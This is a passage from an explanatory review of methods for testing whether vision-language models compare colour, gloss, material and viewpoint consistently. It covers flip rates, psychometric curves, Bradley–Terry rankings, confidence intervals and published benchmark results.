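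Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, studied such variation without repeats. They made many images with the same amount of evidence for the right answer but different irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the shapes. They used the variation between these images in place of the variation between repeats at higher temperatures. They also read the logits and found that, among images of equal difficulty, the chosen answer was more likely to be right when it had a bigger lead. This held for all four models on the simple judgements of contrast, size and shape that they analysed. They left out one model's size task because it scored near chance. Where the logits are available, they should show an alteration weakening the model's preference before any answer changes.

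### How much accuracy reveals about consistency

When a question has two options, a model's accuracy before and after an alteration limits how many of its answers can have changed, but the possible range can be wide. Testers still often report the two accuracies and treat a small difference as a sign of robustness.

Let a1 and a2 be the accuracies on the original and altered pairs, and let b be the share of pairs on which the model is right both times. It is then wrong both times on 1 − a1 − a2 + b. With two options, the answer behaves as required exactly when it is right both times or wrong both times, so agreement is 1 − a1 − a2 + 2b. The largest possible b is the smaller of the two accuracies, and the smallest is a1 + a2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. Putting these into the formula gives the limits that Geirhos and colleagues state:

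|a1 + a2 − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a1 − a2|

If a model is 80% accurate in both conditions, its answers can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of pairs. In the worst case, out of 100 jacket pairs, it gets 20 wrong that it had right and 20 right that it had wrong, so 40% of its answers flip while its accuracy stays the same. If the mistakes in the two conditions are independent, 32% of answers flip on average. When accuracy is 95% in both conditions, at most 10% can flip. High accuracy in both conditions therefore guarantees high consistency, but 80% is too low to guarantee much.

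A fall in accuracy sets a minimum on how many answers changed. If a model's accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.65, at least 15% of its answers must have changed. This minimum is weaker with three or more options, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without changing its accuracy.

McNemar's test, which Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues use to compare models with people, checks whether two accuracies measured on the same questions differ by more than chance. It uses only the pairs that changed. If x pairs went from right to wrong and y from wrong to right, the statistic is (x − y)² / (x + y), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The statistic is 10 when x is 30 and y is 10, but 0 when both are 20, although 40 answers changed in both cases. The test therefore can't replace a measure of consistency.

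### Separating bias from lost sensitivity

A flip rate doesn't show why answers changed. For that the tester needs pairs with a range of real differences, from jackets that are far apart in shade to jackets that match. Plotting how often the model says "left" against the size of the difference gives the psychometric function, a standard tool in research on human perception. It is usually an S-shaped curve, and Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, use the common logistic form:

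probability of "left" = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

For the jackets, x is how much darker the left one is on a lightness scale from 0 to 100. It is negative if the right one is darker. The balance point m is the difference at which half of the model's answers are "left". Without bias, m is 0. The slope k measures how sharply the answers change with the difference.

Suppose that the slope k is 0.5 in the original light. One new lamp shines mostly on the left jacket, so that jacket has to be 5 points darker than the right one before the model calls the pair even. Another light is so dim that the photographs are grainy, and k falls to 0.2. The table gives the share of "left" answers.

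| Light | Right darker by 10 | Right darker by 4 | Equal | Left darker by 4 | Left darker by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (m = 0, k = 0.5) | 1% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| Lamp on the left jacket (m = 5, k = 0.5) | 0% | 1% | 8% | 38% | 92% |
| Dim and grainy (m = 0, k = 0.2) | 12% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 88% |

On pairs that differ by 4 points, accuracy falls from 88% to about 68% under the lamp and 69% in the dim light. These accuracies are nearly equal, but the curves show that the errors differ. Under the lamp, nearly all the errors occur when the left jacket is the darker one, and the model still distinguishes shades as sharply as before. In the dim light, the model makes errors whichever jacket is darker, because it has lost information.

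A balance point may shift because of the lamp, a general tendency to answer "right", or both. The tester can separate the two effects by moving the lamp to the other jacket, which reverses the lamp's effect but leaves the general tendency unchanged.

Both problems occur in practice. Kumaran and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 which of two circles was larger and found a strong bias against answering "below". The fitted curve implies that it would give that answer only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were equal. Hu and colleagues showed people and eight image classifiers (older networks that only assign labels) pictures on a scale from duck to rabbit. The classifiers were generally more sensitive than people, with steeper curves, but also more biased, with balance points further from the middle of the scale.

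A model that sometimes answers at random, even on easy pairs, will never reach 0% or 100%. The fit needs an extra term for these lapses, or the estimated slope will be too shallow.

### Rankings that need no right answers

The psychometric function requires a measured difference for every pair. Without measurements, the tester can show the model every pair from a set of jackets and estimate their darkness from its answers. The Bradley–Terry model gives each jacket i a positive strength s_i, and the probability that the vision-language model calls jacket i darker than jacket j is s_i / (s_i + s_j). The tester finds the strengths that best fit the answers. If black has a strength of 9 and charcoal 1, the vision-language model is expected to call black darker in 90% of comparisons. The logarithms of the strengths are positions on a scale, and the difference between two positions replaces x in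 the logistic curve.

When "about the same" is an allowed answer, a common extension adds a tie term, t√(s_i × s_j), to the denominator. With t = 1, black wins 9/13 of the comparisons with charcoal (69%), ties 3/13 (23%) and loses 1/13 (8%). Two equally strong jackets tie a third of the time. Discarding ties would exaggerate the gap between jackets that the model can hardly tell apart.

To test consistency, the tester fits the scale separately for each kind of light. If the jackets move closer together on the scale, the model has become less sensitive or its answers have become noisier. If two jackets switch order, the light has affected one fabric more than the other. Only the jackets' order and the distances between them are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero. A jacket that wins every comparison gets an infinite strength, so the set has to include jackets similar enough that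 the model's choices vary.

The fit will produce a ranking even when the answers contradict each other. Testing for transitivity can detect these contradictions. If a model rates black as darker than charcoal and charcoal as darker than navy, it must also rate black as darker than navy to be consistent. This test doesn't require knowing the true shades.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a label-free test along these lines for language models that grade written answers. For each of 650 questions, a model compares all 15 pairs from six answers, in both orders. One score is the share of pairs judged inconsistently across the two orders. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed. Across thirteen models, these scores had rank correlations of about 0.8 to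 0.9 with results on two benchmarks that have correct answers. That is encouraging, but the study covers only text, and a correlation across models doesn't show that any one consistent model is accurate.

For jackets, the method's score needs a correction for chance. Random answers to the three pairwise comparisons among three jackets form a cycle in only two of the eight possible outcomes, so a model that guesses passes 75% of the time. The test also has to show each pair in both orders. Otherwise, a model that always says "left" passes if black is always to the left of charcoal and navy, and charcoal is always to the left of navy.

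The third change concerns ties, where a model judges two jackets equally dark. Two differences can each be too slight for an eye or a camera to detect and still add up to a visible one. A model that ties black with charcoal and charcoal with navy, but calls black darker than navy, may therefore be describing the jackets accurately, even though a valid ranking would require black and navy to tie as well. The only clear errors are cycles of definite answers, such as judging black darker than charcoal, charcoal darker than navy, and navy darker than black.

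### How many independent cases a test contains

Suppose a tester makes 20 variants of each of 50 original pairs and gets a consistency of 80%. If the 1,000 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±2.5 points. But results from the same pair are usually correlated, because a close pair tends to fail under more alterations than an easy one. If the 20 variants of each pair always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 50 independent results, and the interval would be about ±11 points.

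Most tests fall in between. With m variants per pair and a correlation c between their results, the effective number of results is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)c. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 results are equivalent to about 149 independent ones, and the interval is ±6.4 points. Adding 50 pairs would narrow the interval far more than adding 20 variants of each existing pair.

The bootstrap accounts for this without a formula. The tester draws 50 pairs at random from the original 50, allowing the same pair to come up more than once, and keeps all the variants and repeats of each. They recompute the score, repeat this a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Subtracting the repeat flip rate in each round gives an interval for the alteration's effect. If the same jacket appears in several pairs, those pairs are also related, so it would be safer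 to draw jackets instead of pairs.

Repeating trials doesn't add cases either. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues ran each of their 3,000 trials seven times per model with different random seeds. The resulting 21,000 answers per model are useful for measuring noise, but they still cover only 3,000 trials, and three of the five tasks reuse the same arrangements of objects.

Estimating kappa precisely takes many trials. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they added intervals to published comparisons of people and image classifiers, the general gap between people and machines was still supported, but many differences between individual models were not. The intervals were widest when accuracy was near its floor or ceiling, where kappa was also underestimated if there were few trials.

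A result of zero flips also needs an interval. If none of 50 pairs flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 6%.

When Feng and colleagues ran two models ten times each, the variance of the order-swap score was below 0.00001, and changing the temperature made little difference. This doesn't show that the models' individual answers were stable, because each score is an average over nearly 10,000 comparisons, and verdicts could flip in both directions while the average hardly moved.

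### Refusals, unreadable replies and model updates

Models sometimes decline to answer, perhaps because the question is about a face or the photograph is too dark. Suppose a model answers all 100 original pairs, refuses on 20 of the altered ones and repeats its answer on 72 of the other 80. Its consistency is 90% if refusals are left out and 72% if they count as failures. Treating a refusal as a third possible answer would make a model that refuses everything perfectly consistent. It is best to report both percentages and the refusal rate.

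How a tester scores refusals matters because models may refuse on the pairs they would get wrong. Kumaran and colleagues told a model to withdraw its answers about contrast unless it estimated at least a 60% chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7% of them, although 91.2% of those had been right. Accuracy was 92.2% before the withdrawals and 99.95% on the answers that remained, so a tester who dropped the withdrawn answers would conclude that the model almost never makes a mistake.

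Replies that a program can't read cause similar trouble, as they did for the version of CogVLM built for locating objects. Taking the option with the highest logit instead raised its scores, but Schmalfuss and colleagues warn that this method can overstate a model's performance by counting an answer that the model would never have written. Only the written reply matters to someone using the model through a chat window.

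When the answer should reverse, the formula for raw consistency in *PARC* only requires the second answer to differ from the first. Applied literally, it would count "left" followed by gibberish as a successful reversal, so the tester should require the opposite answer. A program that searches for the word "left" will also misread "the right one, not the left". Checking a hundred or so replies by hand takes little effort and helps find such errors.

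The provider of a closed model may change it during the test without changing its name. If the tester runs all the original pairs on Monday and all the altered ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the lighting. Running both kinds in random order spreads the effect of any update over both. It also helps to send the same 20 original pairs at the start and end of every day. If their answers change between days more often than the usual repeat flip rate, that suggests the model has changed.

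## Lighting: colour, gloss and material

A change in lighting can alter every pixel in a photo of a jacket while the cloth stays the same. To compare the cloth, a model has to separate the effects of the light and the surface, and a photo rarely contains enough information to do this with certainty.

### One pixel, many possible surfaces

The light a camera receives from a matte surface is roughly the surface's reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it, calculated separately for red, green and blue. A white shirt under a warm lamp can therefore look the same to the camera as an orange shirt under a white lamp.

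| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| White shirt's reflectance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Warm lamp | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Light reaching the camera | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Orange shirt's reflectance | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| White lamp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Light reaching the camera | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The white shirt under the warm lamp and the orange shirt under the white lamp produce identical pixels. A white wall behind each shirt would help a viewer tell them apart. If the wall reflects 90% of every colour, the white shirt reflects 89% as much light as the wall in all three colours, while the orange shirt reflects 89% as much red, 62% as much green and 36% as much blue. But the viewer has to know that the wall is white, because an orange shirt against a suitably orange wall under the white lamp would look exactly like the white shirt and white wall under the warm lamp.

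Shape causes the same kind of confusion, because a matte surface turned 60° away from the lamp receives half as much light as one facing it. A charcoal sleeve that reflects 10% of the light can therefore look as dark as the front of a black jacket that reflects 5%. How glossy a surface looks also depends on the viewpoint, because a shiny surface reflects much of its light in one direction. Under a small bright lamp, patent leather has sharp highlights that move when the camera moves. Under an overcast sky it has few highlights and can look much like matte leather.

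### How constant colours and gloss are for people

People are the usual standard of comparison, but their colour constancy depends heavily on the task. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024) report in *Color constancy in real-world settings* that past laboratory results ranged from 15% to 80% of perfect constancy. Their own participants came close to perfect when they identified the colour of an absent but familiar object in an office under five different lights.

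Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, describe how to calculate such percentages. Participants in virtual reality memorized a grey lizard under neutral light. They then spent a minute under a coloured light and tried to pick the same lizard from five. One of the five had the original surface. Another had a different surface colour, which made it send the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light. Choosing the first counts as 100% constancy and choosing the second as 0%. Two of the other lizards fall between these points, and one lies beyond 100%.

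Constancy was high in the ordinary scenes. It fell when the experimenters put the lizard on a leaf whose colour did not change with the light, and when they altered the scene so that its average colour no longer followed the light. Both changes remove clues like the one the white wall provides. A neural network that Heidari-Gorji and colleagues trained to predict reflectance showed similar drops, though it was not a vision-language model. The five-lizard design would suit vision-language models because it measures where an answer falls between the surface's colour and its apparent colour, whereas a two-way choice shows only whether the answer was right.

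People judge gloss less consistently. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues cite an experiment in Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2023), *Color and gloss constancy under diverse lighting environments*, which found that people showed limited gloss constancy when the lighting or the object's shape changed, and that different people made much the same errors.

### Matching materials under new light

For *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues rendered single objects on a wooden surface. They gave each of 15 realistic base materials nine combinations of roughness and metallic settings, for a total of 135 materials. The objects had ten shapes: a sphere, an irregular blob, and spheres with ridges or bumps of varying fineness. The light came from six panoramas, including ones of a machine shop, a small cathedral and a Chinese garden.

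There were 3,000 trials across five tasks. The 420 participants gave 21,000 answers, seven per trial. Each of 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) was also run seven times on every trial.

In the simplest task, the viewer sees a reference object and two candidates, and picks the candidate made of the same material as the reference. The candidates have the same lighting and shape as each other, but either their lighting or their shape differs from the reference's. A viewer who compared only brightness would often choose wrongly. Suppose the reference reflects 40% of the light it receives, and the candidates reflect 40% and 70% but receive half as much light. The reference has a brightness of 0.40, the right candidate 0.20 and the wrong one 0.35, so the wrong candidate is closer to the reference in brightness.

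People chose correctly in 80.2% of cases. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.0%, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 75.7%. Both sizes of the older LLaVA-1.6 scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. The difference between people and Qwen is clearer when the trials are split by what had changed.

| Task | People, new light | Qwen3.8-27B, new light | People, new shape | Qwen3.8-27B, new shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
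| Two candidates | 77.3% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Two candidates, with context images | 74.4% | 76.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% |
| Three candidates, with context images | 62.1% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 55.8% |

Qwen did slightly better than people when the light changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. If the trials were split evenly across the tasks, as the participants were, each figure is based on about 300 trials, too few for a lead of one to three points to mean much. The gap of eight to ten points for shape is more convincing, but the three tasks reuse the same arrangements of objects, so they do not confirm the result independently. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the artificial shapes may account for part of the gap, since people may generalize better to unfamiliar objects.

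The trials that were hard for people also tended to be hard for Qwen, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. This is some evidence that both use similar information in the images, although a trial with two nearly identical candidates would be hard for any method.

### Context images and extra candidates

The second task adds images as context, which could help a viewer work out how the light or the shape affects appearance. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues conclude that models can use this context, because accuracy rose on the 20% of trials that were hardest for each model without it. The rise was larger for small models, and larger for new shapes than for new light.

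This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model does badly on some of its hardest trials partly by chance, so its score on them would tend to rise on a second attempt even without context. Over all the trials, accuracy fell with context for nine of the twelve models. Gemma-4-31B dropped from 75.7% to 65.4%, and people dropped from 80.2% to 77.3%. InternVL3.5-8B gained 5.2 points and Gemma-4-12B gained 3.5, so context may help some models. Repeating the first task on the same hard trials would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

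Adding a third candidate hurt people and Qwen about equally. After correction for guessing, scores fell by 0.09 for people and 0.10 for Qwen.

In the fourth task, people and models see six candidates, up to two of which match the reference, and must select every match. People chose exactly the right set in 21% of trials and Qwen in 11%. Most models selected too many candidates in 40 to 50% of trials, compared with 30% for people.

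### Calling different materials the same

In the last task, the viewer sees two objects and answers three questions: whether they are the same material, which looks glossier and which looks more metallic. With no reference to match, all the larger models except LLaVA-1.6 did as well as people or better on the first question. Gemma-4-31B scored 71.2%, Qwen3.8-27B 68.3% and people 63.3%.

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also compared the three answers with one another. They took the pairs whose roughness or metallic settings actually differed and grouped them by which differences the viewer had reported. People called the materials the same most often when they had reported no difference, less often when they had reported a difference in gloss, less again for metallicness, and least often (14%) when they had reported both. Qwen called the materials the same more often than people did in every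 group, including 39.5% of the time when it had reported both differences.

Such answers do not strictly contradict each other, because the same material can look glossier in one light than in another. A person might notice the differences in gloss and metallicness, attribute them to the light and reasonably answer "same". But "same" was wrong for these pairs, and Qwen's answers about gloss and metallicness affected its verdict much less than people's answers affected theirs. Qwen seems to favour "same", much as some models favour "left", so a test of constancy also needs pairs in which the cloth has changed.

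People's judgements of gloss also changed with the lighting. When two objects had identical roughness and metallic settings but were lit differently, people reported a difference in gloss 62.8% of the time and in metallicness 43.7% of the time. A change of shape had less effect (36.6% and 25.7%). Lighting affected Qwen's answers about as much as people's, but shape affected them less. When the shape changed, Qwen reported a difference in gloss 22% of the time and in metallicness 9.7% of the time.

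Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues then used a Bradley–Terry model with ties to put the six lights on a scale of how glossy they made objects look. The scales for people and Qwen were very similar. Objects looked glossier in the machine shop and the Chinese garden, and less glossy in the cathedral.

A model whose answer to "Which looks glossier?" changes with the light may therefore be answering as a person would, so a tester needs new human answers under every light. If the question is about the material itself, the rendering program's settings give the right answer, and people's impressions could be misleading.

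### Colour in photographs

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* uses tests that are closer to everyday pictures. Most of its roughly 250 items are photographs or videos, and a few come from classic psychology experiments. In some items, the model must judge whether a wall that looks tinted under coloured light is still white. In others, it must judge the size of a distant object or the shape of a plate seen at an angle. On average, models did better on shape than on colour or size, but individual models' scores ranged from below 20% to above 90%, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro near the top.

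Larger models did better on both colour and size. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 10 more points on colour and 13 on size. Parameter count explained only about 10% of the variation between models on colour, compared with 31% on size.

These scores may overstate how well models allow for the light. Most walls are white, so a model could answer "white" from general knowledge without examining the lighting. The study raises this possibility and distinguishes real colour constancy from a by-product of the training data. A jacket partly avoids the problem because it could be almost any colour.

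*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recolouring an image changes a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with colour. It used 493 images and nine recoloured versions of each, with the hue shifted by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole image, in the object that the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region. A model passed an image only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine versions.

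| Model | Images passed |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 38.7% |

GPT-4o's score is low partly because the rule is strict: a model must get all ten pictures right to pass. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right on 92.6% of individual pictures would pass only about 46% of the time. InternVL2.5-78B's score would correspond to 98.5% accuracy on individual pictures. The pass rate also mixes accuracy with consistency, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times fails. And because one wrong answer in ten is enough to fail, ordinary variation between repeated answers can lower the pass rate even if the recolouring has no effect.

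Shifting the hue is also a poor imitation of new light. It turns a red jacket green or blue but leaves white, grey and black unchanged, whereas a coloured lamp also tints white and grey surfaces. The test therefore measures whether odd colours distract a model, not whether the model can allow for the colour of the light. The *ColorBench* task closest to the jacket example asks models to compare colours within an image. GPT-4o scored 66.3% on it, or 71.3% with step-by-step reasoning, while people scored 79.8%.

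Models can give the same colour different names even when the light stays the same, which complicates the seemingly simpler test of asking for a colour's name before and after a change of light. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed models 957 plain squares of colour and asked them to name each one 100 times. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one square on all 100 attempts, while Qwen2.5 had two.

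A model's colour vocabulary also affects how consistent its answers seem. GLM4.1V called many different blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". If dimmer light darkened a blue shirt, GLM4.1V would probably keep its answer and Qwen2.5 might change it, even if both had detected the same change. Requiring the models to choose between two shirts avoids this problem.

### Colour illusions

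In some illusions, what counts as an error depends on whether the question is about pixels or surfaces. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, made 19,000 realistic images, half of them with an illusion and half without. There were three types:

- In 8,000 contrast images, two patches stand on backgrounds of different brightness, which can make equal patches look unequal.
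- In 9,000 stripe images, dark stripes have a similar effect on the colours between them.
- In 2,000 filter images, a colour filter removes every pixel of, say, red from a photograph, although a uniform in it may still look red.

Five people judged each image, and it counted as an illusion if at least three of them were deceived.

Before further training, GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaVA were barely better than guessing at the contrast and stripe comparisons, even without an illusion. Mao and colleagues therefore trained several open models on images without illusions until they got more than 75% of such images right, but their accuracy fell sharply on the illusions. When asked to judge by pixel values, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave the pixel answer on 35.4% of the contrast illusions and the answer people gave on 41.2%. The remaining 23.4% matched neither, so human-like perception explains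 only some of the errors. Asking about human perception instead hardly changed the results. The model reliably distinguished the two kinds of question only after training on both. It then gave the pixel answer to 83.9% of the pixel questions and the human answer to 79.0% of the perception questions.

On the filter images, LLaVA-1.5 gave the human answer 67.8% of the time and the pixel answer 20.0%. Mao and colleagues say the model was deceived when it gave the human answer, because they had asked about pixel values. Someone who wanted to know the colour of the uniform would call it perceptual constancy, because the model names the colour of the cloth rather than the filtered colour. Both people and LLaVA did this more often in complex scenes than with single objects, which suggests that the surroundings help. Knowing what colour things usually are could also help, as with the white wall.

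Famous illusions make poor test material because models may have learned the answers. When Mao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain the images in an earlier collection, it used words such as "well-known" or "famous" for 59.3% of them. It also correctly said that two grey squares in a picture from the web were identical, but failed on a new picture with the same grey. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) guards against this well by showing each classic illusion alongside an altered version and control versions of both.

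Models may also judge surfaces reasonably well without understanding where the light comes from. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) reports a test with real photographs in which some shadows pointed the wrong way. The 19 open models read a shadow's direction well above chance, but were at chance when judging whether that direction was physically consistent with the scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro did modestly better than chance but far worse than people. Failing at this need not rule out constancy, because people can have good colour constancy and still be rather poor at estimating the light itself, as Heidari-Gorji and colleagues point out.

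### Brightening a picture and changing its light

In tests by Schmalfuss and colleagues, models were less consistent after brightening than after any other image change that should have left the answer the same, yet Qwen3.8-27B slightly outscored people under new light. These results are compatible, partly because the scores are similar. Models gave the same answer before and after brightening 80% of the time, a consistency of 0.60 after correction for chance. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy under new light was 79.9%, which also becomes 0.60 after correction, though the match is a coincidence because consistency and accuracy are different measures. The brightening result looks weak because models were more consistent after blur or rotation, while Qwen3.8-27B's result looks good because people found the task hard.

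Brightening an image has much the same effect as using a stronger lamp. If a lamp doubles in power, the light from every part of the scene doubles, so doubling the original brightness values gives the same picture, apart from clipping and the camera's own processing. Replacing a cathedral's lighting with a machine shop's moves the highlights and alters the contrast and colour across the object. This may remove some clues to the material but add others, whereas strong brightening mostly removes detail from pale areas.

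The tasks and models also differ. Schmalfuss and colleagues averaged results from 22 models from 2023 and 2024 that compared everyday photographs, while Qwen3.8-27B was the best of twelve models in a 2026 study of rendered materials. Both studies tested LLaVA-1.6-34B. It was the most consistent of its family in the earlier study, averaging 0.63 across all alterations, but it could not match materials at all in the later one. A model can therefore be fairly consistent on ordinary comparisons and still be unable to match materials, a task on which newer models now come close to human performance.

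A test could separate these explanations by applying both alterations to the same rendered pairs and using the same models. The tester could double the lamp's power, brighten the original picture by the same factor, and then replace the light with a different panorama. A model that failed only on the brightened picture would probably be reacting to clipping or another side effect of the filter.

### What rendered objects and open models cannot settle

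The objects in *AppCon-Bench* are solid shapes without folds or seams, and each stands alone in one lighting environment. A jacket on a hanger casts shadows on itself, and two jackets in a real shop or street may be in different light. Morimoto, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Human color constancy in cast shadows*, note that sunny outdoor scenes usually combine sunlight with light from the sky, so a viewer has to allow for the light separately in each place. The black jacket in the sun and the charcoal one in the shade pose this harder problem. A good score on images with one light each is weak evidence of how well a model would compare those jackets, or skin tones under varied light.

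Photographs could be easier or harder for the models than renderings. They contain familiar objects that give clues about the lighting, but also camera processing and clutter that the renderings lack. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues propose repeating the tests with more realistic shapes or real pictures. This might also show whether the models' weakness with new shapes is specific to bumpy spheres.

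They tested no closed models, which might do better or worse. Open models have improved quickly at the two-candidate task, from 60.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B to 72.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 77.0% for the slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B, so a leading closed model might well beat people. But more capable models have not always handled colour better. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4o passed far fewer recoloured images than the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B when neither reasoned step by step.

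## Pose and viewpoint: objects and faces

Two photographs of the same jacket can differ because someone rotated the image, the camera moved, or the jacket hangs differently. Tests often group all three under "pose" or "viewpoint", but they affect a comparison differently because only moving the camera or changing how the jacket hangs can change which parts of it are visible.

### Turning the picture, moving the camera, moving the subject

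| Change | Effect on the image | What it hides or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the picture by 90° | The same pixels in new positions | Nothing |
| Moving the camera round the jacket | Surfaces look narrower or wider, and highlights move | Hides one side and reveals another |
| Changing the jacket's pose, such as raising a sleeve | The cloth changes shape and catches the light differently | Folds hide some cloth, and an open front reveals the lining |

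Rotating a picture doesn't change the evidence in it, though a model may find it harder to interpret because most photographs are upright. In *PARC*, models kept their answer on 83% of pairs after a 90° turn. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a picture has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. It changes which answer letter stands for which angle in every prompt, so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for skill.

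Moving the camera and turning the subject can produce the same outline in the image but different lighting on the subject. Turning a head under a fixed lamp changes which part of the face is lit, while moving the camera around the person does not. To test viewpoint alone, a tester has to move the camera and keep the lamp and the subject still.

### When the relevant part is out of view

A change of viewpoint can leave a question with no correct answer. Suppose the question is which jacket has the larger logo, and the charcoal jacket's logo is on its back. From the front, nobody can tell. A model forced to choose between left and right would be guessing, and that guess should not count as inconsistency. The tester should note in advance which parts each view shows, then either drop such pairs or offer "cannot tell" and treat it as correct. Questions about overall colour can be answered from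 most viewpoints because any patch of cloth is enough, but questions about a logo or a pocket often can't.

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish a real contradiction between two photographs from a part of the scene that is merely out of view. Each of its 300 pairs shows one scene from two positions, with an object or a blemish added to one photograph by an image generator. In half of the pairs, the other photograph shows the same spot without the addition, so the two contradict each other. In the rest, that spot is out of view in the other photograph, so the two are compatible. A model that treats any difference as a contradiction will find one in every pair and score 50%.

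All twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 54.3% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 49.0%, while two open models labelled every pair compatible. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is almost six points, so even the best score is weak evidence of any ability. The best of twelve models would probably score a little above 50% even if they all answered at random.

The same study asked models to count objects across two views. If each view shows three chairs and two of them appear in both, the right answer is four. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 81.5% of the time when both views showed the same objects, so counting one view was enough, but only 50.0% of the time when each view showed something the other lacked. GPT-5.5 fell from 70.0% to 38.5%. The drop suggests that models have trouble matching objects between pictures, though some of it may come from scenes with more objects to count. With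 the jackets, a model might treat a pocket that is out of view as missing.

### Judging how the camera moved

In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of matching more directly with VRRPI-Bench, which contains about 1,500 pairs of frames from indoor videos. Between the two frames, the camera has moved sideways round an object and yawed (turned to the side) to keep it roughly central. The model has to choose between "Move left while yawing right" and "Move right while yawing left".

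The scores are macro-F1, an average that weights the two answers equally. Random guessing scores about 0.5. Always giving the same answer scores only about 0.33 on a balanced set, which probably explains why several models seem worse than random.

| | 7 Scenes videos | ScanNet videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Best other vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SIFT, an older point-matching program | 0.89 | 0.63 |
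| LoFTR, a newer point-matching program | 0.99 | 0.92 |

People scored 0.91 on a mixed sample of 40 pairs. LoFTR finds points that appear in both images and calculates the camera's movement from them, so its scores show that the frames contain enough information to determine that movement.

Deng and colleagues then swapped the two frames in 300 cases, which reverses the correct answer. GPT-5 reversed its answer 59.7% of the time, and most other models were near or below the 50% expected by chance. After correction for chance, GPT-5's consistency is 0.19, whereas the older models in *PARC* averaged 0.46 when the images in an appearance comparison were swapped.

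GPT-5's low accuracy could explain most of its failures to reverse its answer when the frames are swapped. A model that is right about 65% of the time in each order, with independent mistakes, would reverse its answer on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs, and GPT-5 did so slightly more often. Deng and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to grasp that swapping the frames reverses the movement, but the swap test isn't clear evidence of a fault beyond low accuracy.

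These questions test spatial judgement, not appearance. A model that can't say which way the camera moved might still see that one jacket is darker than another. When the camera only rolled, turning about its own line of sight, GPT-5 scored 0.47 at naming the direction, compared with 0.83 to 0.99 for the other five kinds of movement. No model scored above 0.57 on rolls. A roll only rotates the picture, and models in *PARC* mostly kept their answers about appearance after a much larger rotation. The two studies used different models and pictures, but failing to name a change of viewpoint evidently need not prevent a model from comparing appearance across it.

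The results suggest that models have trouble with comparisons that depend on matching parts. Deng and colleagues also asked how an object's position had shifted between two frames. GPT-5 scored 0.58, while most other models scored near 0.28, which is about the score for guessing. (Deng and colleagues call GPT-5 near-saturated on this task, but a score of 0.58 doesn't support that.) Models would probably be less consistent at comparing the stitching on a jacket's left cuff in two views than at comparing the overall shade of two jackets, because comparing shade requires little matching of parts.

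### The same object from another angle

Several recent studies come closer to comparing appearance across viewpoints. *Seeing from Another Perspective* (2025) has 2,132 questions about 90 scenes filmed from several directions. In one of its six categories, models must identify the same colour, shape or pose from different cameras. This is close to what a jacket test requires, because the camera changes while the object stays the same.

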